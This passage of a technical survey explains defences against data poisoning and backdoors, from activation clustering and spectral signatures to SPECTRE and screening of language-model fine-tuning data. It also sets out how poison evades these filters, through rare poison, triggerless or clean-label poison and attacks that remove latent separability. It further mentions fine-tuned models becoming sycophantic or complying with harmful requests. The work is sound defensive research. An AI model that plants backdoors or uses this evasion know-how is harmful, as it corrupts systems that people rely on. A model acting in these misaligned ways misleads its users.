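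Finally, an algorithm called k-means divides the shortened vectors of each class into two clusters. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It is looking for the clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ that minimise the total squared distance between the vectors $z_i$ and the centre $m_c$ of their own cluster:

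$$\min_{C_1,\,C_2}\ \sum_{c=1}^{2}\ \sum_{i\in C_c}\|z_i-m_c\|_2^2$$

With k set to 2, k-means splits every class into two clusters, including classes without any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of the two is poisoned.

### Three rules for judging a cluster

The most thorough rule is exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and lets it classify the examples in that cluster. Because the new model has never trained on the poison, it should classify a stop sign with a note as a stop sign. Let $l$ be the number of examples that the new model assigns to the label they carry in the dataset, and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as poison if

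$$\frac{l}{p} < T$$

where the default threshold $T$ is 1.

If a "speed limit" class of 1,000 pictures contains 100 altered stop signs, k-means might separate those 100 from the rest. A model trained without them might then classify 4 of them as speed limits, 90 as stop signs and 6 as other signs. The ratio of speed limits to stop signs is 4/90, or about 0.04, so the defender removes the cluster. The result also identifies stop signs as the source class, the true class of the poisoned pictures. If the class had been clean, k-means might have split it into 560 and 440 pictures. A model trained without the 440 would still classify most of them correctly. If it classified 400 as speed limits and 20 as warning signs, the ratio would be 20.

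This rule costs an additional training run for each cluster that the defender tests separately. (Retraining without the data from one source, a method that relies on provenance records, works in a similar way.)

The defender can also compare the sizes of the clusters, which needs no retraining. A clean class tends to form a single cloud, which k-means cuts into two roughly equal halves, as *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) explains. In a poisoned class, the smaller cluster should contain about as many examples as the attacker contributed. The defender sets a limit on the share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and treats any cluster below that limit as poison. With a limit of 15%, the defender in the example would remove the cluster of 100 pictures and keep both halves of the clean class.

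The remaining rule uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters fits the data. For each example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster:

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The score of the class is the average of $s_i$ over its examples. It approaches 1 when both clusters are compact and far apart. If the score exceeds a threshold, the defender concludes that the class consists of two groups and treats the smaller one as poison. Chen and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on clean data if possible, and otherwise setting it between 0.10 and 0.15. A score of 0.10 means that, for a typical example, the other cluster is only about 11% farther away than its own.

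### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

The researchers tested the method on three datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner. They poisoned all ten classes at once, labelling altered zeros as ones, altered ones as twos and so on. They attacked LISA, a set of American traffic signs, with the stop signs described above. The third dataset was film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, where they added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative.

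The table shows how well k-means separated poisoned from clean examples. Accuracy is the share of examples that k-means put in the correct group. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Dataset | Poison in the attacked class | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| LISA | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10% | 100% | 100% |

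To test whether the activations were necessary, the researchers also clustered the raw MNIST images in the same way. With 10% poison, accuracy fell to 58.6% and F1 to 15.8%. With 33% poison, accuracy was 90.8% and F1 was 86.4%. Most of the separation at the lower rate therefore came from what the network had learned during training.

On the film reviews, k-means split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The researchers summarised each cluster with a topic model, which picks out characteristic words. The large cluster produced words such as "bad" and "dull", while the small one produced "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature. A person can identify the trigger and the source class from this summary without reading every review. For images, the researchers averaged the pictures in each cluster, and the average of the poisoned "speed limit" cluster was recognisably a stop sign.

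The method might fail on a class with natural subgroups, because k-means could separate the subgroups and leave the poison mixed in with one of them. To test this, the researchers merged the sevens, eights and nines of MNIST into one class and poisoned it with altered fours, fives and sixes. The method detected the poison with 99.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.7%. They also poisoned LISA's varied class of warning signs with stop signs and speed limit signs, and k-means separated the poison perfectly.

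Their explanation is that the network has to tell fours from nines, so an altered four keeps activations close to those of ordinary fours. Sevens, eights and nines now share a label, so training does not require the network to tell them apart. In each of these tests, however, poison from several source classes seems to have carried the same trigger. In an open network, several attackers might poison the same class with different triggers, and the experiments do not show whether two clusters would be enough then.

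The decision rules were less consistent than the clustering. The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for six of the ten classes on which they compared the rules. The value for the poisoned version of each class comes first, followed by the value for the clean version.

| Class | Silhouette score | Share in smaller cluster | Reclassification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ones | 0.33 / 0.11 | 15% / 42% | 0 / 8.92 |
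| MNIST, twos | 0.10 / 0.08 | 15% / 43% | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| MNIST, sevens to nines | 0.15 / 0.11 | 15% / 30% | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| LISA, speed limits | 0.13 / 0.11 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| LISA, warning signs | 0.09 / 0.09 | 29% / 45% | 0 / 5.83 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, negative | 0.30 / 0.07 | 9% / 44% | 0.01 / 315.5 |

No silhouette threshold works for all of these classes. A threshold of 0.12 causes no false alarms but misses the poisoned twos and warning signs. Lowering it enough to catch the poisoned warning signs would flag several clean classes, including the clean warning signs, which have the same score. Cluster size is also unreliable when there is a lot of poison. The smaller cluster made up 29% of the poisoned warning signs and 30% of the clean class of sevens to nines, so a limit that separated them would have to fall between those two figures. Only reclassification kept poisoned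 and clean classes well apart in all ten cases, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for automatic use.

After finding the poison, the defender can delete it and train again from scratch. The researchers also tried a faster repair: they gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued training on those examples alone. On a version of MNIST with 33% poison, this took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training a new model took 80 passes through the full dataset. Before the repair, the model misclassified roughly a third of a test set of clean and altered digits. Afterwards, its error rate was at most 1.6% for any digit.

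### Rare poison and poison in the majority

These tests used a lot of poisoned data. On LISA, the researchers could not plant a backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class, so they could not test detection at those levels. Other attacks need far less poisoned data, such as the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

A short calculation shows why k-means has trouble with rare poison. Let $\beta$ be the share of poison in a class, $d$ the distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean vectors, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the clean vectors in the direction in which they vary most. Putting the poison in a cluster of its own lowers the average squared distance to the centres by $\beta(1-\beta)d^2$. If the clean vectors form a bell-shaped cloud, cutting that cloud in half lowers it by about $(2/\pi)\sigma^2$. The best division therefore isolates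 the poison only if

$$\beta(1-\beta)\,d^2 > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2$$

With 10% poison, the two centres must be at least 2.7 standard deviations apart, which a strong trigger can achieve. With 1%, the required distance rises to 8 standard deviations. If a dataset of 1,000,000 examples has ten equal classes and an attacker puts 250 poisoned examples into one of them, the poisoned share of that class is 0.25% and the required distance is 16 standard deviations. At shorter distances, k-means splits the honest examples in half instead, and the poison ends up in one of the halves. Both halves are then large and mostly clean, so they would pass the size and reclassification rules.

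*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a 2020 attack that planted a backdoor in a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, by altering a very small percentage of its training data. Activation clustering did not detect it, and neither did spectral signatures, a related method that scores examples one at a time.

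The size and silhouette rules can also fail when there is too much poison, because both depend on poison being the minority in its class. If one contributor supplies most of the examples in a small class and poisons them all, the smaller cluster contains everyone else's honest examples, and the defender deletes those instead. An open network with many small classes offers more opportunities for this than a large public dataset does.

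As with any trial run, the defender also has to train for long enough that the network learns the backdoor.

A model trained without the clean-label poison would probably still assign it the label it already carries. The reclassification ratio would then be high, and the cluster would pass as legitimate even if k-means had separated it perfectly.

### Subtle triggers

Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that the method would be hard to evade, because the attacker does not control the network's design or training and cannot easily predict its activations. Later tests found that an attacker may be able to evade it without predicting the activations.

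Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, attacked CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with six triggers that a person would hardly notice. Two triggers changed the whole image very slightly, and the others changed only a few pixels. They tested each trigger with poisoned images from one, three or nine source classes, making 18 attacks. Each attack used 500 to 600 poisoned images, roughly a tenth of the target class. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 86% to almost 100% of test images.

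The researchers tested activation clustering on a wide and a compact version of the same kind of network. For each network, they favoured the method by choosing the silhouette threshold that caught the most attacks without a false alarm on clean data. The best thresholds were 0.52 for the wide network and 0.29 for the compact one, far above the recommended 0.10 to 0.15. Even with these thresholds, the silhouette score missed many of the attacks. A defender with no clean data for calibration would have to guess the threshold and would probably do worse.

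They then assumed the defender already knew which class was under attack, and measured how much poison the smaller cluster contained. The averages below are calculated from their results for the individual attacks. The false positive rate refers to clean images in the attacked class.

| | Wide network | Compact network |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 91% | 72% |
| Lowest and highest recall | 79% and 99% | 23% and 96% |
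| Average false positive rate | 5% | 31% |
| Attacks with a false positive rate above 10% | 4 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

On the wide network, k-means usually separated the poison well, so the silhouette rule seems to have been the weaker part. On the compact network, the clusters themselves were often wrong. In the worst case, the defender would have removed 23% of the poison and 42% of the clean images. The attackers had not tried to evade the method. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, so a defender would have had little warning that one was unsuitable.

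Xiang and colleagues compared this with cluster impurity, a method that estimates the number of clusters from the data. It blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the network's classifications change, since blurring tends to destroy a small trigger. It worked well against most of the attacks on the compact network, but it detected none on the wide network because it found only one cluster in every class.

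Their own method searches for a small pattern for each pair of classes, rather than clustering. Adding the pattern moves images from one class to the other, and subtracting it changes the classification of suspect training images. The method detected all 18 attacks with one false alarm on clean data. After the researchers removed the images it flagged and retrained, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time. The search adds faint patterns to pixels and subtracts them, which has no direct equivalent for words.

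High silhouette scores can also occur without any poisoning, because a clean set of images can look like two groups. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, studied what they call natural backdoors, triggers that work on models trained only on clean data. Adding the word "tomatoes", for example, changed one sentiment classifier's result for 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues applied activation clustering to image models with natural backdoors and calculated silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with a natural trigger. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. They attribute this to the triggers' use of features that the model had learned from ordinary data. Their test concerned inputs to a finished model, so it does not measure how well the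 method finds poisoned training examples.

### CUBE and later versions for text

The film-review test in 2018 used a small convolutional network, a design developed mainly for images. In 2022, Cui and colleagues adapted the approach to pretrained language models in a method called CUBE. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), CUBE learns a representation of each text, clusters the representations, and filters out the suspect clusters. It relies on poisoned texts forming compact minority clusters because they share a trigger.

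Researchers still use CUBE, which is now four years old. In the 2026 work, it supplies a first list of suspect texts, and the defender then looks for words or phrases that are unusually common in that list. The defender uses these as an estimate of the trigger to train the backdoor out of the model. If the trigger is a type of sentence structure, the defender looks for a recurring grammatical pattern instead. This method tolerates more false positives than deletion does, because a list with some honest texts in it can still reveal the trigger. But the researchers did not measure CUBE's precision or recall, and they acknowledge that its errors could weaken the repair.

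Some evidence suggests that the separation Chen and colleagues observed also occurs in much larger models. For *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and plotted its final-layer activations in two dimensions. Inputs with a trigger formed clusters clearly separate from ordinary inputs. Activations for different triggers formed different patterns in the middle layers but came together in the final layer, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' choice of the last layer in 2018. However, the researchers knew which inputs contained triggers, and a visible gap on a plot is weaker evidence than measured recall. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also notes that the method often depends on a distinct trigger, so the activations may separate less clearly without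 one.

Generative language models also lack the class labels that Chen and colleagues used to sort the activations before clustering. Later filters for these models instead use the gradient of each training example, which describes how that example would change the model's parameters. GraCeFul (2025) clusters the examples by their gradients. *GradSentry* (2026) treats GraCeFul as the best earlier filter for fine-tuning data and includes CUBE as an older method for comparison.

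## Scoring examples by the direction in which activations vary most

Activation clustering has to separate the poisoned examples as a group. When that group is small, k-means tends to split the clean examples in half instead. With spectral signatures, the defender scores each example individually and discards those with the highest scores. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the method in the same year that activation clustering was introduced.

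### How a few examples stretch the cloud

If a network produced only two activation values per example, the examples in a class could be plotted as a cloud of points on a sheet of paper. A point's projection onto a straight line through the centre of the cloud is the place on the line nearest to that point. If the cloud is long and thin, the projections are more spread out on a line that runs along it than on one that runs across it. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the projections from the centre, measures this spread. The top direction is the direction of the line with the greatest variance. The same definitions apply to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of values per example.

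Adding a few poisoned examples well off to one side of the cloud raises the variance along any line that points towards them. If it rises enough, the direction of greatest variance turns towards the poisoned examples, and they lie far out along it. Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature because the set of variances along a cloud's main directions is called its spectrum.

They expected training to produce the trace because a trigger predicts the label so strongly that the network would learn to amplify it. When they applied the method directly to the images, the signal was too weak to detect.

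### From activations to a score

The defender trains a network on all the data, takes one class at a time and records a vector of activations $h_i$ for each of its $n$ examples. Subtracting the class average $\bar h$ from every vector puts the centre of the cloud at zero. The top direction $v$ is the vector of length 1 along which the centred data vary most:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i \qquad\qquad v=\arg\max_{\|u\|_2=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot u\big)^2$$

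Mathematicians call $v$ the top singular vector of the centred data. Each example's score is its squared projection onto $v$:

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender discards the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The centre filter described earlier also measures distance from a class average, but it adds up the variation in all directions. Suppose there are 1,000 independent activation values, each with a variance of 1. A clean example's squared distance from the centre averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Poison 10 units away adds only about 100, so many clean and poisoned examples overlap. Measured only along the line towards the poison, the squared distance averages about 1 for clean examples, and the poison still adds about 100. Tran and colleagues saw the overlap on real images, where the lengths of the activation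 vectors only partly separated clean and poisoned examples.

The defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to discard. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times that limit from each class. Even with an exact limit and perfect scores, precision in the poisoned class cannot exceed 67%. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so they filter all of them. With ten equal classes and poison in only one, overall precision is at most 6.7%.

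### A guarantee, and results on images

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poison is far enough from the clean data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poison in the class (less than half), $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

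If this condition holds, there is a cut-off score with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples below it. The required distance between the two averages grows as poison becomes rarer, from about 11$\sigma$ with 5% poison to 24$\sigma$ with 1% and 49$\sigma$ with 0.25%. The method can work at shorter distances, since the researchers did not try to find the smallest possible constant.

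The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. Each attack added 250 or 500 marked images from one class to the training data under another class's label. In the 16 main runs, the attacks succeeded on 74% to almost 100% of marked test images before filtering.

The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs. After retraining, the networks assigned marked images to the attacker's class at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

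The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, and the next worst left 24. These runs also had the weakest and second-weakest backdoors, respectively, so a weakly learned backdoor seems to leave a weaker trace. In both runs, too few poisoned images remained to restore the backdoor.

A class with natural subgroups could be a problem for the filter if the class's activations varied most between those subgroups. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added marked pictures of cars to it. The filter found all of the poison in all eight runs, which again used poison rates of 5% and 10%.

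### Why rare poison can escape

A small example shows how the method fails at lower rates. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 1 along the line that points towards the poison, and a variance of 4 along another line at right angles to it. The larger variance might reflect something harmless, such as the length of the texts. The poison has the same spread as the clean data, but its centre lies 10 units away. A formula from Tran and colleagues' proof then gives the total variance along the line towards the poison:

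$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\times 10^2$$

| | 5% poison | 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the line towards the poison | 5.75 | 1.99 |
| Variance along the other line | 4 | 4 |
| Average score of clean examples | 1.25 | 4 |
| Average score of poisoned examples | 91.25 | 4 |

When 5% of a class of 5,000 examples is poisoned, the activations vary most in the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The defender discards 375 examples, including all 250 poisoned ones. When only 1% is poisoned, the activations vary most in a direction unrelated to the poison, so the scores measure only harmless variation. The defender then discards 75 examples, and on average fewer than one of them is poisoned.

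The poison is just as far from the clean data in both cases, so a score along the right line would expose it. But the method chooses the wrong line when less than about 3.1% of the data is poisoned. This may be why spectral signatures missed the very rare poison in the 2020 reinforcement learning attack mentioned earlier.

### SPECTRE

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in real networks. They added truck images with a one-pixel trigger to CIFAR-10 and labelled them "deer". The table shows how often the attack still worked after filtering and retraining.

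| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral signatures filter discarded clean images and kept the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the remaining data. With 250, it failed on the same dataset where Tran and colleagues had usually succeeded, so the exact trigger, class pair or training procedure seems to matter.

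SPECTRE corrects the choice of direction by whitening the data, or rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the worked example, dividing the values along the high-variance line by their standard deviation, 2, makes the clean variance 1 along both lines. With 1% poison, the total variance is 1 along one line and 1.99 along the line towards the poison, which becomes the top direction.

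The defender has to estimate how the clean data vary without knowing which examples are clean. If the defender divided by the ordinary variance, which includes the poisoned examples, both lines would have a variance of 1 and neither would stand out. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, a statistical procedure that limits how much a minority of extreme examples can affect the result.

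Such an estimator needs far more examples than there are dimensions, but the network produced 4,096 values per image and each class had only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the vectors to at most about 100 directions, choosing the number separately for each dataset. With the number fixed at 20, it missed all of the poison in at least one test, whereas with the automatic choice it found 87% in the worst case and 98% on average.

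After whitening, SPECTRE combines several directions in one score:

$$\tau_i=\sum_j w_j\,z_{ij}^2$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the whitened projection of example $i$ onto direction $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is larger for directions with more variance. This is the quantum entropy score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). It is meant to give a high score to any example that contributes to unusually large variance, even if the poison is spread over several directions.

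SPECTRE's steps depend on one another. With 125 poisoned images and the one-pixel trigger, it found 124 of them. It found none when the researchers left out whitening, and 51 when they whitened with the ordinary variance.

SPECTRE also worked on clean-label poison. In tests with deer pictures that the researchers had altered and marked with a small pattern, it removed every poisoned image, even when there were only 62 (1.2% of the class). Spectral signatures found none of the 62 in any of the three versions of the attack. Clean-label poison can therefore leave a trace in the activations, at least if it has a trigger.

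The method filters only the class with the highest average score, so it doesn't discard clean examples from the others. It picked the poisoned class in every test where the attack had succeeded more than 33% of the time. But the defender has to estimate how much poison there is, and if an attacker poisons several classes, the method could leave some of them unfiltered.

SPECTRE's later results on other image sets were uneven. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) supplied the method with the class under attack. It separated the poison well in a test on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of ordinary photographs. Hayase and colleagues note that SPECTRE requires access to the training data, and they suggest a version for federated learning.

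### Settings that mattered on code models

Models that read and write code learn from public repositories, where anyone can publish. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how much the settings of spectral signatures matter for such models. They trained models to summarise Python functions in English. Each poisoned function contained a trigger that did not change what the code did, and was paired with the same false summary, that the function loads safely from disk. The trigger was the same in every function ("fixed"), varied at random ("grammatical") or fitted to the surrounding code ("adaptive"). Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

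The researchers varied the number of top directions used for the score (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, both pretrained on code) and the share of data to discard (10% or 15%). They tried the 28 combinations on three triggers at three poison rates, for a total of 252 settings. Earlier studies of code models had usually used ten directions and discarded one and a half times as much data as was poisoned. The table compares that practice with the best combination in each case.

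| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The number of directions mattered most at 1% poison. The attacks still succeeded 98% of the time on average when scoring used one to three directions, but only 11% of the time when it used ten or more. This fits the worked example, since rare poison may affect a lower-ranked direction even if it doesn't determine the top one. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

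Discarding more data also reduced the attack's average success rate, from 78% when the defender removed 10% of the examples to 67% when the defender removed 15%. As with the centre filter, removing a fixed share discards many clean examples when poison is rare. Neither model was consistently better. CodeBERT did better against the fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 did better against the adaptive one.

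Although more poison should be easier to detect, the defence did worse with it, probably because more was left after filtering. A filter that finds 95% of the poison in a dataset with a 10% poison rate still leaves about 0.5%, and a backdoor can need much less than that. Le and colleagues found that recall, the share of poison the filter finds, was a poor guide to whether the defence worked, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. The share of clean examples in the remaining data was a better guide, at 0.76. Only someone who already knows which examples are poisoned can calculate either measure, so researchers can use them to compare settings, but a defender can't use them to choose one.

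Choosing the number of directions also requires a rough idea of the poison rate. Le and colleagues suggest looking for a model that does suspiciously well on its own test data. In their experiments, 10% poison raised the score for summaries from 17.7 to about 26, while 1% hardly changed it. This works only if the test data is also poisoned, because the model then scores higher when it reproduces the attacker's summary.

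When the trigger was adaptive, the poisoned functions that the filter missed with CodeBERT's activations tended to be longer and more complex than those it caught, whereas with CodeT5's they tended to be shorter and simpler. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on ordinary properties of the code, similar to the harmless variation in the worked example.

In a short test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer code model with 1.5 billion parameters, only 1% of the data was poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of 10 lowered the adaptive trigger's success rate from 25% to 12.5% and the grammatical trigger's from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time, even though less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned. All of these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that there were few test cases.

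### Poisoned code without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, published in August 2025, is about models that write code from a description. The poisoned examples had no trigger and paired an ordinary description with code that worked as described but contained a security flaw. The experiment used 1,200 training examples, of which 60, 120, 180 or 240 were poisoned. The three models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, which also learns from the grammatical structure of code.

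The table shows recall, followed by precision, for spectral signatures.

| Poison rate | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% / 5% | 28% / 14% | 8% / 7% |
| 10% | 5% / 5% | 21% / 21% | 8% / 8% |
| 15% | 5% / 7% | 25% / 42% | 6% / 9% |
| 20% | 2% / 3% | 25% / 50% | 12% / 25% |

These figures imply that the filter flagged about 10% of the data in almost every test. Flagging 10% at random would give a recall of 10% and a precision equal to the poison rate. CodeBERT's activations performed at or below chance, and AST-T5's were little better than chance. Filtering with CodeT5+'s activations caught two to three times as much poison as random flagging would, but still missed about three quarters of it. CodeBERT was also by far the weakest at writing code, so it may not have learned the task well enough to represent the difference between clean and poisoned examples.

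Activation clustering did no better overall. Its highest F1 score was 0.40, at a 20% poison rate. On clean data, one version wrongly flagged about 61% of the examples.

The best results came from Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known unsafe patterns and needs no trained model. It found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones, for a recall of 58% and a precision of 30%. It had an advantage because the harmful part of each example was a security flaw in the code, and it would not help with poisoned text such as a film review.

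### When poison does not separate

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume that poisoned examples are separated in activation space from clean examples with the same label. In 2018, Tran and colleagues saw this separation as a barrier to designing new attacks. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that the separation held for a diverse set of earlier attacks, but attacks built to remove it succeeded.

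Better settings would not remove this weakness. Whitening the data, as SPECTRE does, or adding more directions only makes an existing difference easier to find. If the activations of clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution, no score calculated from those activations can tell the examples apart. A backdoor can work without a visible difference in activations, because it only has to make the network give the attacker's answer. High recall against older attacks is therefore little evidence that one of these filters will catch an attacker who has read the research, or that data are clean when the filter finds no poison.

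Poisoned and clean activations can also fail to separate even when the attacker has not tried to hide the poison. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes poison that changes how features are associated across many examples. No single example needs to look unusual, and the researchers expect the activations to resemble those produced by ordinary associations. They conclude that a defender would need outside assumptions about the data to tell the two apart. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still lists spectral signatures among the first lines of defence, but describes most defences applied during training as largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors.

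One response is to change the training so that poisoned examples are easier to detect. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) introduced confusion training, in which the defender trains a model on the suspect data and extra batches designed to obscure the normal relationship between an example's content and label. These batches get much more weight than the suspect data. The model then fails to learn most clean examples but still learns most backdoor examples, because the link between trigger and label survives. The defender can flag the examples whose given labels the model still predicts. The paper reports better results than 14 earlier defences. The method doesn't need a gap in the activations, but it needs the backdoor to be easier to learn than the ordinary task under these conditions, which an attacker might also be able to prevent.

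Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 method that the survey describes, aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) keeps the spectral approach, but its filter for a finished model assumes that the defender has more information, namely a small set of clean examples and another set that contains the attack's triggers. The researchers call this "a strong, near-oracle assumption". The filter is therefore better suited to investigating a known attack, as is the distance ranking that Wallace and colleagues tested.

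## Screening fine-tuning data for large language models

Fine-tuning data for a language model usually consist of prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. The neighbour vote, the centre filter and activation clustering all rely on class labels, which free-text answers don't have.

Poisoned data may also change a model's general behaviour instead of teaching it a wrong label. A poisoned assistant can still answer questions correctly but be more flattering, more partisan or more likely to help with a crime. The change may appear on questions unlike the data that caused it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on insecure code gives harmful answers to evaluation questions outside that training data.

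Examples that are individually harmless can also do harm together. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. On a test set of direct harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% before fine-tuning, 62% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 81% after fine-tuning on Dolly. In a related model, Llama-3-8B, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning, but the model was more inclined to comply overall. The researchers attribute this to the cumulative effect of all the examples, some of which contribute more than others.

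### Measuring a trait as a direction

In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), this work found that how far training data project onto such a direction correlates strongly with how much the trait changes after fine-tuning. A defender could therefore use the projection to estimate the change before fine-tuning.

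To find a direction, the defender needs answers that show the trait and answers that don't. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite. The direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. If $h(x,y)$ is the average activation vector over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are answers with and without the trait, the direction is

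$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i,y_i^+)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i,y_i^-)$$

The defender then compares each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat y_i$ that the model would have given without fine-tuning, and measures the difference along $v$:

$$s_i=\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

Suppose there are only two activation values, the direction (scaled to length 1) is (0.6, 0.8), and the model's own answer lies at (1, 1). A training answer at (2, 3) differs from it by (1, 2) and scores 2.2. Another at (5, −2) is more than twice as far away but scores 0, because it differs only in ways unrelated to the trait. An outlier filter would rank the second answer as more suspicious.

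The defender can compute this score before fine-tuning, but like an embedding check, it can't reveal a backdoor that the model hasn't learned yet.

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of score to the tendency to comply with harmful requests. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complied and one that refused, and used the layer that best separated the two kinds of answer. Generating the model's own answer to every training prompt would have been slow, so they used the activation at the last token of each prompt instead.

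To test the score, they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and counted harmful answers. They repeated the test with other ranking methods, including Llama Guard, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on examples from the Dolly dataset. The model gave harmful answers to 12.8% of requests before fine-tuning, and to 37.0% after training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

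| Ranking method | Trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest risk scores | Trained on the 1,000 with the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DataShield (activations) | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| LARF (activations) | 81.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard (language-model judge) | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Bi-Anchoring (gradients) | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 77.5% | 65.0% |

Llama Guard was good at finding risky examples, but fine-tuning on the examples it rated safest still did more damage than fine-tuning on random ones. Its low risk ratings were therefore not evidence that an example was safe to train on. Fine-tuning on DataShield's lowest-scoring examples made the model safer. Across three models, two datasets and three test sets, DataShield's highest-scoring examples did the most damage in 16 of 18 comparisons.

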